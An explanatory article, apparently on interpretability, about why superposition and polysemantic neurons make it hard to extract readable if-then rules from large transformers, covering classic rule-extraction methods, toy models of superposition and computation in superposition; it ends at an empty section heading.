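# Why superposition and distributed features make it hard to extract rules from large transformers

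## What does it mean to extract rules from a neural network?

Rule extraction means restating what a trained neural network does as if-then rules that a person can read. A neural network computes its answers using many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs are mostly right. The weights determine everything the network does, but a person who reads them learns almost nothing about why two inputs got different answers. Rules are easier to work with. For example, a doctor can check the rule "if the tumour is larger than two centimetres and the patient is over 60, predict relapse" and say where it goes wrong.

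Rule extraction predates the current interest in explaining AI. *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks* (El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado, 2023) reviewed 89 papers, the earliest from 1988, and found that most of the methods suit shallow networks, which have few layers between input and output. Current language models are transformers, with dozens of layers and billions of weights. Methods that build rules from a network's parts work only if each part stands for something. The parts of a transformer mostly don't, because unrelated features share neurons, which researchers call superposition, and one computation can run through several components at once.

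A rule is a statement that a condition on the input or inside the network produces, raises or lowers an output or another internal quantity. Rules are built from predicates, which are yes-or-no conditions with a stated meaning, such as "the text mentions a Canadian city". "Unit 212 is above 0.37" is also a yes-or-no condition, but a rule that contains it explains very little until someone can say what unit 212 tracks.

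Extracted rules are usually scored by fidelity, which measures how often they give the same answer as the network. Fidelity differs from accuracy, which compares answers with the truth, and a high score can mislead. In *Extracting Refined Rules from Knowledge-Based Neural Networks*, Towell and Shavlik (1993) took rules from a network that finds splice junctions, the places where a cell cuts unneeded stretches out of its genetic message. The rules matched the network on 93% of the training examples, including 95% of those the network got right but only 31% of those it got wrong. The rules therefore shared most of the network's successes but few of its mistakes, as one would expect of two different procedures that both solve the task fairly well. Faithfulness is a stricter standard that measures how well an account describes the computation the network performs, and not only its answers.

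### Looking inside, or not

Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995), in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules*, proposed the classification that the field still uses. It sorts methods by the form of the rules, the quality of the rules, how much computation they need, how well they carry over to other networks, and translucency, meaning how much of the network's interior they use. Most later reviews keep only translucency. If-then rules are not the only readable form; some researchers extract automata, machines that move between a finite number of states.

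A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its outputs. A pedagogical method treats the network as a black box and uses only its inputs and outputs. The standard example is TREPAN (Craven and Shavlik, 1995, *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*), which queries the network and grows a decision tree from its outputs. Eclectic methods combine the two approaches, for instance by examining the units but writing rules that go directly from input to output.

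Pedagogical extraction is appealing for transformers because it ignores the network's interior, however complicated that is. But it cannot show how the network reached its answers, and it may produce many rules. In *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, Thrun analysed a network with five hidden units that modelled a robot arm, looking for rules that separate safe joint positions from ones that would drive the arm into its table. His method proves each rule correct for the network as a whole. About 11 rules covered half of the input space, but 10,000 rules covered only 84.4%, because the boundary between safe and unsafe positions is curved and each rule describes a box.

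### One unit, one rule

The decompositional idea is easiest to see in a single unit. For example, a unit might have four yes-or-no inputs, A, B, C and D, and a bias of −10. Each input adds 4 to the unit's total when it is on, and the unit fires if the total is positive. With *k* inputs on, the total is 4*k* − 10, which is −2 for two inputs and +2 for three. The unit therefore reduces to one rule: "if at least 3 of {A, B, C, D} are on, then the unit fires".

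A computer that has not been given this pattern has to search for it. The simplest search, which Towell and Shavlik call SUBSET, checks sets of inputs and keeps each set that is enough to make the unit fire regardless of the other inputs. For the unit above, it finds the four possible triples and the set of all four inputs, then discards the larger set as redundant. This leaves four rules of the form "if A and B and C".

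Searching for rules quickly becomes impractical because *n* inputs have 2ⁿ subsets. Four inputs give 16, and thirty give more than a billion. The number of rules can grow just as fast. For example, a unit that needs any 10 of its 20 inputs takes 184,756 separate "and" rules to describe. Early researchers capped the length of the rules to keep the search manageable, but this did little to make the results easier to read. Towell and Shavlik report that in 1988 Saito and Nakano allowed at most four conditions per rule and still got more than 400 rules for one of their network's 23 output units.

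Towell and Shavlik's own method searches directly for M-of-N rules, which hold when at least M of N listed conditions are true. Their earlier paper, *Interpretation of Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the example of a unit with seven inputs and a threshold of 10.9. Three links have weights near 6.1 and four have weights near 1.1. The algorithm groups links of similar weight and replaces each weight with its group's average. It then checks whether the weak group can change the outcome. One strong input plus all four weak ones comes to 10.5, just below the threshold, while two strong inputs alone reach 12.2. The weak links never change the outcome, so the algorithm deletes them, leaving the rule "2 of {A, C, F}", where A, C and F are the strong inputs. In less clear cases, it tests deletions against the training examples and then retrains the biases to compensate.

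Grouping reduces the computation from exponential to roughly cubic in the number of links per unit. SUBSET produced 322 rules with 87% fidelity on the task of recognising promoters (short DNA sequences that switch on a gene). The M-of-N method reached 99% fidelity and extracted nine rules from a promoter network with about 3,000 links. Towell and Shavlik rightly call these rules "somewhat murky", but there are few enough for a biologist to work with.

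### Joining the layers

A decompositional method extracts a rule for each unit, but these rules refer to other units, so the method has to replace each hidden unit with the conditions in that unit's rule. If the output rule is "if X, then class 1", and the hidden unit X has the rule "if A and not B, then X", substitution gives "if A and not B, then class 1". In *Eclectic Extraction of Propositional Rules from Neural Networks*, Al Iqbal (2011) repeats this step until the rules for the whole network contain only the original inputs, but concedes that without a final round of logical simplification they would be as incomprehensible as the network.

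*DeepRED* (Zilke, Loza Mencía and Janssen, 2016) extended substitution to networks with several hidden layers. The algorithm first fits a decision tree that predicts the network's answer from the activations of the last hidden layer. The tree yields rules such as "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1". For each term in such a rule, the algorithm fits another tree on the layer below, and so on down to the inputs. It then merges the rules by replacing each term with the rules found for it in the layer below. If h₂ > 0.5 has three such rules and h₁ ≤ 0.6 has two, any rule for one term can pair with any rule for the other, so one rule becomes six. A rule with three terms and five rules for each term becomes 125 rules, each with its own terms to replace at the next layer down.

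Zilke and colleagues tested DeepRED on five small networks. The one with the most inputs took in 784 pixels and had hidden layers of ten and five units. About 46% of the 141 runs reached the limit of 10 gigabytes of memory or 24 hours. Even a successful run could produce a long set of rules. DeepRED extracted a perfect set from a network that computes the parity of eight inputs (whether an odd number of them are on), but the set had 128 rules with eight terms each. Plain if-then rules cannot state parity any more briefly, even though it has a short description in other terms.

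A successor, REM-D, uses a better tree-learning algorithm and substitutes earlier to save memory, but its running time is still exponential. *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik, 2021) introduced ECLAIRE, an algorithm that learns rules to predict the network's output directly from each hidden layer. Given the rule "if h₂ > 0.5 and h₁ ≤ 0.6, then class 1", it labels each training input by whether the whole condition holds, then learns rules that predict this label from the original inputs, rather than translating the two terms separately. As a result, the numbers of rules add instead of multiplying. With the tree learner used in the experiments, the running time grows as *dN*³*m*, for *d* hidden layers, *N* training examples and at most *m* units in a layer.

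Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared the algorithms on six tasks, two of which show the range of outcomes. In the XOR task, each input is a list of ten numbers between 0 and 1, and the label depends on whether exactly one of the first two rounds up to 1. In the letters task, the network distinguishes 26 letters with 95% accuracy. The pedagogical baseline fits a decision tree to the network's answers without using its internals.

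| Method | XOR: fidelity | XOR: rules | Letters: fidelity | Letters: rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRED (updated tree learner) | 88.1% | 9,150 | 4.1% | 16,203 |
| REM-D | 88.2% | 3,337 | 4.0% | 13,144 |
| ECLAIRE | 91.4% | 87 | 55.7% | 1,219 |
| Pedagogical baseline | 53% | 1 | 60.3% | 468 |

On XOR, looking inside the network helps a lot. Neither of the two relevant inputs predicts the label on its own, so a tree learner given only inputs and answers finds nothing to split on, and its single "rule" always guesses the same label. The decompositional methods do better because the hidden layers have already combined the two inputs. On letters, the black-box baseline beat ECLAIRE, the two older methods did no better than chance, and no method came close to describing the network. (A variant of ECLAIRE that also learns from the raw inputs reached 64.7%.) None of the networks in the study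 had more than 250 hidden units.

ECLAIRE also trades detail for speed. Its rules connect the inputs to a condition on some hidden layer, and that condition to the answer, but they do not describe how one hidden layer computes the next. This omission doesn't matter to someone who wants a compact classifier, but someone who wants a faithful account of the computation loses much of what the decompositional approach was meant to provide.

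### What the methods take for granted

Decompositional extraction rests on four assumptions, and the early papers are fairly open about them.

One assumption is that each unit stands for one predicate. Towell and Shavlik could assume this because they built their networks by translating existing biological rules into labelled units, which they then trained. Inspection suggested that training left most of the labels valid. They also say that randomly configured networks, which means nearly all others, violate the assumption. Thrun explains that when a network's representation is distributed, "individual hidden units typically do not represent clear, logical entities". DeepRED and ECLAIRE avoid the problem by putting thresholds on units without interpreting them, and by eliminating the units from the final rules. That works when the inputs are readable, like a tumour's size. But a language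 model's inputs are long strings of words, and a rule that lists acceptable words at hundreds of positions would be useless.

Extraction also needs activations that divide into on and off. The worked unit above meets this requirement only approximately. Under the logistic function, the smooth S-shaped curve that older networks use, a total of −2 gives an activation of 0.12 and a total of +2 gives 0.88. Towell and Shavlik steepened the curve by a factor of five or more, which brings both values very close to 0 and 1. Most later networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which outputs zero for negative totals and passes positive totals through unchanged, so "on" can be any positive number. *NN2Rules* (Lal and Mithal, 2022) handles such units exactly by attaching a formula to each rule that gives the unit's output as a weighted sum of the inputs whenever the rule's condition holds. For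 networks whose inputs are categories, the resulting rules agree with the network on every input. The number of combinations is again a problem, because a unit that reads from *p* others with *n* rules each may face *n*ᵖ combinations, although a fixed ordering of the input features lets the algorithm skip many of them.

Rule extraction also relies on the assumption that few inputs matter. Deleting the weak links in the seven-input example was safe because four links of weight 1.1 could never change whether the unit fired. Twenty such links would total 22, twice the threshold, and could fire the unit with every strong input off. Towell and Shavlik attribute most of the disagreements between their rules and their networks to this kind of cumulative effect from weak links that the rules omit.

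The last assumption is that correct rules for each layer combine into correct rules for the whole network, which is doubtful when the rules are approximate. If each layer's rules were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, ten layers together would be right about 60% of the time. This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors are not independent and some will cancel, but Thrun warned in the 1990s that approximate methods could suffer from cumulative errors in deep networks. He wrote that "Neural networks are their own best description" and doubted that compact and accurate rules exist for arbitrary networks at all.

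Another approach is to retrain the network so that rules are easier to extract, as González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz did with deep networks in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*. This is much less attractive for a large language model, because retraining is expensive and the retrained model is no longer quite the one that needed explaining.

### The parts of a transformer

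A transformer language model predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word, from the tokens before it. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the design in terms of the residual stream. At each token's position, the stream starts as a vector representing that token, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers. Every layer reads from the stream and adds something back to it. A final matrix then turns the stream at the last position into a score for each token in the vocabulary. Because every component adds to the stream, each score is a sum of the components' contributions, apart from a rescaling step.

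Attention heads move information between positions. Writing $x_j$ for the stream at position $j$, a head adds the following to position $i$:

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij}\, x_j W_{OV}, \qquad a_i = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{x_i W_{QK} X^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)$$

Here $X$ stacks the stream vectors of all positions up to $i$, and $d_k$ is a fixed size that keeps the scores in a reasonable range. The query-key part, $W_{QK}$, scores how well each of those positions matches the current one, and the softmax turns the scores into weights $a_{ij}$ that sum to one. The output-value part, $W_{OV}$, determines what the head copies from the positions with high weight. In "A report about the Impressionists has", a head might give most of its weight to "report" and copy the information that the subject is singular, which favours "has" over "have". Because the weights sum to one, the weight on "report"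 also depends on how strongly every other word matches.

Feed-forward layers, also called MLPs, treat each position separately:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_u g(x \cdot w^{\text{in}}_u)\, w^{\text{out}}_u$$

Each neuron $u$ takes a weighted sum of the stream's coordinates, with its input pattern as the weights, passes the sum through a non-linear function $g$, and adds its output pattern to the stream, scaled by the result. This is close to the worked unit, which also applies something like a threshold to a weighted sum. Ferrando and colleagues note that applying a non-linearity to each neuron separately encourages the network to align meaningful properties with single neurons, which makes neurons the natural place to look for predicates. However, a neuron's inputs are the coordinates of the stream rather than yes-or-no conditions, and nothing in the design gives a single coordinate a meaning.

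A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "this text is in French". Researchers usually model a feature as a direction in the space of activations. The further the activation vector extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. A feature may correspond to a single neuron, but it doesn't have to.

None of the four assumptions holds well in large transformers. Superposition stores more features than a layer has dimensions by using overlapping directions, so one unit no longer matches one predicate. Because the directions overlap, active features also interfere with the readings of others, which blurs the line between on and off. When several attention heads share one operation, a rule written for one of them is incomplete because no single head holds the whole condition. Many feed-forward neurons each make a small contribution,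 so the assumption that few inputs matter fails. When a computation builds up gradually over many layers, it has no clear boundaries between steps where rules could be composed.

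## Why does one neuron rarely stand for one concept?

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) ran a large body of text through a small language model and found that one neuron in an early layer responds to the word "factors" after "prime", the fragment "International Coven", and many other unrelated phrases. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. An accurate rule for this neuron would need a long list of unrelated phrases joined by "or", and every later rule that mentioned the neuron would have to include that list.

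Researchers noticed that single neurons mix concepts before transformers existed. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces the observation to Nguyen and colleagues, who in 2016 described neurons that "represent strange mixtures of ideas", and notes that Hinton had discussed the possibility in 1981. A neuron can become polysemantic in several ways, and how much it hinders rule extraction depends on which one occurred.

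### Rotation, composition and superposition

A representation is usually called distributed when no single neuron represents the concept of interest. Olah (2023) points out in *Distributed Representations* that the word covers quite different arrangements.

The most harmless reason is a rotated code. Suppose a layer has two neurons and represents two features, $f_1$ and $f_2$, each either 0 or 1. If each feature has its own neuron, the rules are trivial. If both feature directions are rotated by 45 degrees, one neuron carries $(f_1+f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the other carries $(f_1-f_2)/\sqrt{2}$. With a cutoff of 0.5, the rules read off the two neurons are "$f_1$ or $f_2$" and "$f_1$ and not $f_2$". Both neurons look polysemantic, but the features are still at right angles to each other, so an extraction method can recover them exactly if it finds the right axes before writing any rules.

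Composition means building one concept out of several features. Olah borrows an example from Thorpe (1989), in which neurons represent coloured shapes. With four colours and four shapes, a network could use 16 neurons, one for each pair, such as "red circle", or eight, one for each colour and one for each shape. In the eight-neuron code, no neuron stands for "red circle", but every neuron has a clear meaning and the rule is "if red and circle", which is close to ideal for rule extraction. However, this code cannot distinguish a red circle beside a blue square from a blue circle beside a red square, because both scenes switch on the same four neurons.

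Superposition is the case that makes rule extraction difficult. Thorpe's densest code represents all 16 coloured shapes with four neurons, just as four binary digits can represent 16 numbers. Each neuron is on for eight of the 16, so the rule read from it is an arbitrary list of eight coloured shapes. Thorpe also describes a mixed code in which neurons A and B together represent "green" while D and E together represent "square". This code does contain predicates, but they belong to combinations of neurons, so a method that examines neurons one at a time never finds them.

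Composition and superposition trade off because both use the same limited set of activation patterns. Ten on-off neurons have 1,024 possible patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features use all of them. If only one feature occurs at a time, the same neurons can represent about a thousand features, although reading them back takes a non-linear step. Features of real text fall between these extremes, since any one passage has only a few of the properties that passages can have.

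### Two features in one dimension

Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, use a definition of superposition that rules out the rotated code. Each feature $i$ has a value $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$, and the layer's activation vector is the sum $h = \sum_i f_i w_i$. A set of features is in superposition if two conditions hold:

- **Overlap:** the direction of every feature in the set is not at right angles to the direction of at least one other.
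- **Recoverability:** a single decoder, meaning any function that estimates the feature values from $h$, gets every feature in the set right to within a chosen tolerance.

The tolerance refers to $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. Recoverability matters because directions can overlap so much that the information is lost.

The smallest example has two features and one dimension, with $h = f_1 - f_2$. Each feature is present with probability $p$, independently of the other. A decoder can read $f_1$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $f_2$ as $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$:

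| f₁ | f₂ | h | Reading of f₁ | Reading of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the last row is wrong, and it occurs with probability $p^2$. The average squared error for each feature is therefore $p^2$. Dividing by the feature's variance, $p(1-p)$, gives

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is about 0.99 when $p$ is 0.01, and only 0.57 when $p$ is 0.3. A linear decoder does worse. Its best possible $R^2$ is the squared correlation between $f_1$ and $h$. Their covariance is $p(1-p)$ and the variance of $h$ is $2p(1-p)$, so the squared correlation is exactly 1/2, however rare the features are. The linear decoder does worse because $f_1$ is usually absent when $h = 0$ and always absent when $h = -1$, but a straight line has to give different estimates for the two. A poor score from a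 linear probe therefore doesn't show that a feature is missing.

A unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ is on in exactly one row of the table, so the rule extracted from it is "f₁ and not f₂", which describes the unit exactly. Suppose f₁ is "the text mentions a Canadian city" and f₂ is "the text contains Python code". The rule then includes an exception for Python code only because the two features share a dimension. When $p$ is 0.01, f₂ is present on 1% of the inputs that contain f₁, and the unit misses f₁ on those inputs.

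Without the exception, the rule becomes "if the text mentions a Canadian city, then the unit is on". This shorter rule is wrong on only one in 10,000 inputs, a fidelity of 99.99%, so a test on a few thousand random inputs would probably not reveal the error. But it fails on every text relevant to someone who cares about Canadian programmers.

With three features, the rule also starts to depend on the cutoff, and nothing in the network makes one cutoff the correct one. Shi and colleagues place three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, so that each pair overlaps by −1/2. The reading of f₁ is then $\mathrm{ReLU}(f_1 - f_2/2 - f_3/2)$, which is exact when only one feature is present. If two yes-or-no features are present, the decoder reads both at half strength. If all three are present, the directions cancel and the activation vector is the same as for an empty input. With a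 cutoff of zero, the rule for the unit is "f₁, and not both f₂ and f₃". With a cutoff of 0.6, it is "f₁, and neither f₂ nor f₃".

### How much overlap is unavoidable

A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles, so a layer that stores more features than that must accept some overlap. For $d$ directions of length one, the minimum is known:

$$\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \;\geq\; \frac{d(d-m)}{m}.$$

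The bound follows from the $d \times d$ matrix of overlaps $w_i \cdot w_j$. Its diagonal entries are all 1, because each direction overlaps fully with itself, so its eigenvalues add up to $d$. At most $m$ of them are non-zero, because the directions lie in only $m$ dimensions. The sum of the squared entries equals the sum of the squared eigenvalues, which is smallest when the $m$ eigenvalues all equal $d/m$. So the sum is at least $d^2/m$, and subtracting $d$ for the diagonal gives the bound. For five directions in a plane, the bound is 7.5, which a regular pentagon achieves.

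The bound looks much milder at the scale of a language model. Suppose a layer with 4,000 dimensions stores 40,000 features. The squared overlaps must total at least 360,000, but that total is spread over about 1.6 billion ordered pairs, so a typical overlap can be as small as 0.015. If 40 features are present at once and their overlaps have mixed signs, the interference in any one reading is typically about 0.1, against a signal of 1. A cutoff of 0.5 would then almost never be wrong about whether a feature is present.

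This arrangement works much better for the network than for a person writing rules. Each feature's reading depends very slightly on tens of thousands of other features, and no short list of exceptions covers the cases in which enough of these small effects add up in the same direction. Deleting the weak links, as Towell and Shavlik did, would not be safe here because their combined effect can matter.

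### What training produces

The bound does not show that training leads to superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested whether it does, using networks small enough to inspect completely. They also chose the features themselves, so they knew the true list, which nobody knows for a language model.

The input is a list of $n$ numbers, and each number is one feature. It is zero with probability $S$, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into $m$ dimensions and then tries to reconstruct it:

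$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b).$$

Column $i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$. Training minimises the squared error $\sum_i I_i (x_i - x'_i)^2$ over the inputs, where $I_i$ is the importance of feature $i$.

One experiment used 20 features and five dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, the network always kept the five most important features, at right angles, and dropped the other 15. With the ReLU, it did the same when every feature was always present. As the features became rarer, it also began to store others along overlapping directions, starting with the less important features. At first these features formed antipodal pairs, in which one direction is the negative of the other, as in the code $h = f_1 - f_2$.

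Sparsity changes which inputs dominate the loss. When features are very rare, nearly every non-empty input contains just one. The ReLU then removes any negative interference, and a slightly negative bias $b$ removes small positive interference too, so errors come mostly from inputs where features occur together. In the two-feature example, storing f₁ alone and dropping f₂ has an expected squared error of $p$. Storing both has an error of $2p^2$, which is smaller whenever $p$ is below 1/2 and fifty times smaller at $p = 0.01$.

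Elhage and colleagues also varied the importance and sparsity of the features in this two-feature case, training ten networks at each setting. The result jumped between three outcomes: the network ignored the second feature, stored it in superposition, or gave it the whole dimension. So a small change in how common a property is in the training data could determine whether it gets its own unit.

Larger toy networks produced surprisingly regular geometry. With 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the features formed small groups shaped like triangles, tetrahedra, pentagons and antipodal pairs, and each group was at right angles to the others. There isn't much reason to expect the same geometry in language models. Elhage and colleagues suspect that it is partly peculiar to their model, and Shi and colleagues report that features in other toy models form one large overlapping block,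 or clusters and cycles when the features are correlated. If language models did have this geometry, the lists of exceptions would be short, since a feature in a pentagon interferes with only four others.

In the toy models, features that tend to occur together get directions at right angles if there are enough dimensions, while features that rarely occur together share dimensions. This keeps the error low, but the hidden exception to a rule such as "f₁ and not f₂" is then the combination of features that a random sample of text is least likely to contain. When there are too few dimensions, two correlated features can collapse into a single direction, which leaves a rule writer with one predicate where the data had two.

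These experiments resemble the residual stream more than a feed-forward layer, because rotating $h$ and adjusting the weights to match changes nothing. To study neurons, Elhage and colleagues added a ReLU to the middle layer and used ten features and five neurons. They trained 1,000 networks at each level of sparsity and kept the best. Common features got neurons of their own. As features became rarer, neurons carried several, and at some settings the same network had both kinds of neuron. The setup is somewhat artificial, since the task doesn't need a ReLU in the middle and the network bypasses it where possible. Another of their toy networks computes absolute values, which does require the ReLU. It shows that networks can also calculate with features in superposition.

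*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) describes the same trade-off as a budget. Each feature gets a share of a dimension between 0 and 1, and the shares cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions. The most important features get a full dimension and the least important get none. In the paper's model, features in between share dimensions only if their values have heavier tails than a normal distribution (kurtosis above 3). A yes-or-no feature meets this condition if it is present on fewer than about 21% of inputs or more than about 79%. Most predicates that a person would want in a rule about text, such as the one about Canadian cities, are present on far fewer than 21% of inputs.

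### Sharing by accident

A neuron can carry several features because the network has too few dimensions, but *What Causes Polysemanticity?* shows that this can also happen when the network has plenty.

Training starts from random weights, so one neuron will by chance respond to a given feature slightly more strongly than the others. Training amplifies this difference. If something also pushes the network towards sparse activity, such as a penalty on large activations, that neuron ends up representing the feature on its own. Sometimes the same neuron starts with the strongest response to two unrelated features, and it can then end up representing both.

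Collisions between features can be counted like shared birthdays. With 256 features and 4,096 neurons, there are 32,640 pairs of features, and each pair has a 1 in 4,096 chance of starting out most strongly tied to the same neuron. This gives about eight collisions. In roughly half of them the two features have opposite signs, which produces the antipodal code again. This code adds nothing to the loss as long as the two features never occur together, so training does not undo it. About four polysemantic neurons therefore remain even though the layer has 16 neurons for every feature, and doubling the width would only halve that number.

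Such a pair satisfies both conditions in the definition of superposition, even though thousands of neurons are idle. Shi and colleagues therefore also count how many features a decoder can recover per dimension. A count above one shows that the layer holds more features than dimensions, which a list of polysemantic neurons does not show. They add that nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in trained models comes from a shortage of dimensions and how much from rotation or accidents of training. An online essay, *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, adds another possible cause: features that the network represents non-linearly.

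Two features can share a neuron because the network has too few dimensions or by accident. In a trained network, a neuron that carries f₁ and f₂ with opposite signs gives the rule "f₁ and not f₂" in either case. The cause matters more when training a network to have clean rules, because widening the network relieves a shortage of dimensions but only makes accidental sharing less common.

### Neurons in trained language models

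Gurnee and colleagues looked for more than 100 features in seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. They used sparse probes, which are linear classifiers that predict a feature from at most *k* neurons. If a probe works well with only one neuron, that neuron is a candidate for a predicate.

Many single neurons looked like almost perfect detectors of compound words such as "prime factors" and "social security", responding to the compound but not to either word in other contexts. On a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to many kinds of unrelated phrases. Inspecting the strongest responses, a common way of labelling neurons, would not have helped. Over ten billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest responses of the "prime factors" neuron were to part of German words beginning with "Schönhe".

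Combinations of neurons did much better than single neurons. Three neurons in one layer all respond to "social security", and each also responds to many other things, sometimes more strongly. Those other things differ from neuron to neuron, so the sum of the three activations separates "social security" almost perfectly from everything else that Gurnee and colleagues observed. A rule for the sum would be short and readable, while each neuron on its own would need a long list. But the researchers knew which phrase to look for. Someone extracting rules from the network without a phrase in mind would have to guess which of the possible combinations of neurons mean something.

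Some neurons do seem to track a single broad property of the text, and Gurnee and colleagues found examples in the middle layers. One is active on the word "return" only when the surrounding code is in the programming language Go. Another tracks French, and in the smallest model, setting it to zero raised the prediction error on French text by 8% while barely affecting other languages. In the largest model, removing one such neuron raised the error by only 0.2%, presumably because others among its 524,000 neurons have much the same function. This fits the toy models fairly well, since properties of whole documents are common enough to justify a neuron, and there are far too many two-word phrases for each to have one. The first quarter of the layers also has the large input weights and strongly negative biases that an idealised model of superposition predicts, although this evidence is indirect.

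Even the clean neurons don't exactly match the predicates people would choose. The French neuron also responds to French names in other languages, and many of the code neurons stop responding inside comments. One neuron that seemed to respond to hockey players turned out to respond to Canadian things in general.

When a probe needs several neurons to detect a feature, the result is also ambiguous. The neurons might be polysemantic and hold the feature in superposition, or each might stand for one simpler concept that is part of the feature. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of "living female soccer player", which a model could easily build from separate neurons for "living", "female" and "plays soccer". In either case, a probe would score poorly with one neuron and well with three, but only the feature built from separate concepts yields a simple rule with readable parts.

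Later work has mostly confirmed that single labels fit neurons badly. In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) sorted each neuron's activations into several clusters of meaning and described each cluster separately. These descriptions predicted the neuron's activity significantly better than a single-pass description. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) tested how distinctive the activating texts are for neurons and for the features of a transcoder, a sparse stand-in for a feed-forward layer. On the strongest activations alone, neurons scored about as well as transcoder features. Over the full range of activations they scored clearly worse, and a neuron's weaker activations fell into several coherent groups. The full range matters for extracting rules because a rule needs a condition that holds whenever the neuron is active.

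The evidence for polysemantic neurons in *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) is weaker than it seems. In the language model GPT-2, the 30% of neurons most active on one class of IMDB film reviews overlapped by more than 60% with the 30% most active on the other class. However, two random selections of that size would overlap by about 30%. Both classes also consist of film reviews, so a neuron that responds only to films would count as polysemantic.

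Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) make the best case for neurons as units of analysis in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They studied how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects, as in "The parents are". They ranked the feed-forward neurons by their estimated effect on the choice between the singular and plural verb, kept the top ones and fixed all the others at their average activation. About 200 neurons were enough to preserve nearly all of the model's preference for the right form. Features from sparse autoencoders, the learned dictionaries that many researchers use in place of neurons, did no better. Part of the improvement over earlier results came from measuring the neurons themselves. Earlier comparisons used the layer's output, where the neurons' contributions are already mixed together, and circuits built from that output were about 100 times larger.

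Some of these neurons have roles that people can interpret. When the model answers a question such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", one neuron in layer 23 pushes it toward naming a capital. Scaling only this neuron's activation down or up switched the model's top answer from the capital to the state in most of 50 such questions.

These results show that a behaviour can depend on few neurons, but those neurons can still have several meanings. The agreement test uses four sentence templates, and a neuron's other meanings don't affect the results on inputs where they never come up. In the Dallas example, Arora and colleagues traced 257 neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, but the group labels are loose. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group responds to words ending in "un". The labels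 work well enough on questions about Texas, but a rule that used them as predicates on arbitrary text would often be wrong.

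## Can a network compute many rules with shared neurons?

A network has to combine features as well as store them. For example, a language model writing about Michael Jordan might use the rule "if the first name is Michael and the surname is Jordan, then the topic is basketball". One neuron can apply such a rule. If features A and B are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(A + B − 1) is 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. A network with one neuron per rule would be ideal for decompositional extraction, but 1,000 features form 499,500 pairs, and a separate neuron for each pair would require far more neurons than sharing them. Computation in superposition means that a layer computes more non-linear functions than it has neurons.

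### Reading "A and B" from many neurons

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a layer can compute the AND of every pair of its inputs with far fewer neurons than pairs. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs, with a weight of 1 for each and a bias of −1. If *k* of them are on, the neuron outputs *k* − 1, or 0 if none are, so it is off unless at least two are on. No neuron is dedicated to a single pair. To read off "A and B" for two inputs A and B, one averages the outputs of all the neurons that receive both.

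For example, take 1,000 inputs and 40,000 neurons, where each neuron has a 5% chance of reading any given input. A typical neuron then reads 50 inputs, and about 100 neurons read both A and B. If five inputs are on at a time, the average over those 100 neurons is roughly as follows:

| Inputs that are on | Average of the neurons that read A and B |
|---|---|
| A, B and three others | 1.15 |
| A and four others | 0.20 |
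| Five others | 0.02 |

In the middle row, all 100 neurons receive A, so each outputs the number of other active inputs it reads. That number averages 4 × 0.05, or 0.2, so a cutoff of 0.5 will rarely give the wrong result. But with A and ten others on, the average would reach 0.5 even without B, so the scheme works only if few inputs are on at once.

Hänni and colleagues proved that, for a fixed number of active inputs and a fixed tolerance, the number of neurons needs to grow only as the eighth power of the logarithm of the number of inputs. The high exponent makes this guarantee much less practical than it sounds. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million inputs, the eighth power of the logarithm is about 25 billion, before any allowance for constants or the tolerance. Using one neuron for each pair of inputs would take 500 billion neurons.

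The construction also works for other rules that can be written as sums or differences of ANDs. For example, "A and not B" is A minus "A and B". With more neurons, the construction still works when the inputs share dimensions, as they would in a transformer's residual stream. Each neuron's input weights are then the sum of about 50 overlapping feature directions, and someone who doesn't already know those directions can't tell which inputs the neuron reads.

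### The rule for one neuron

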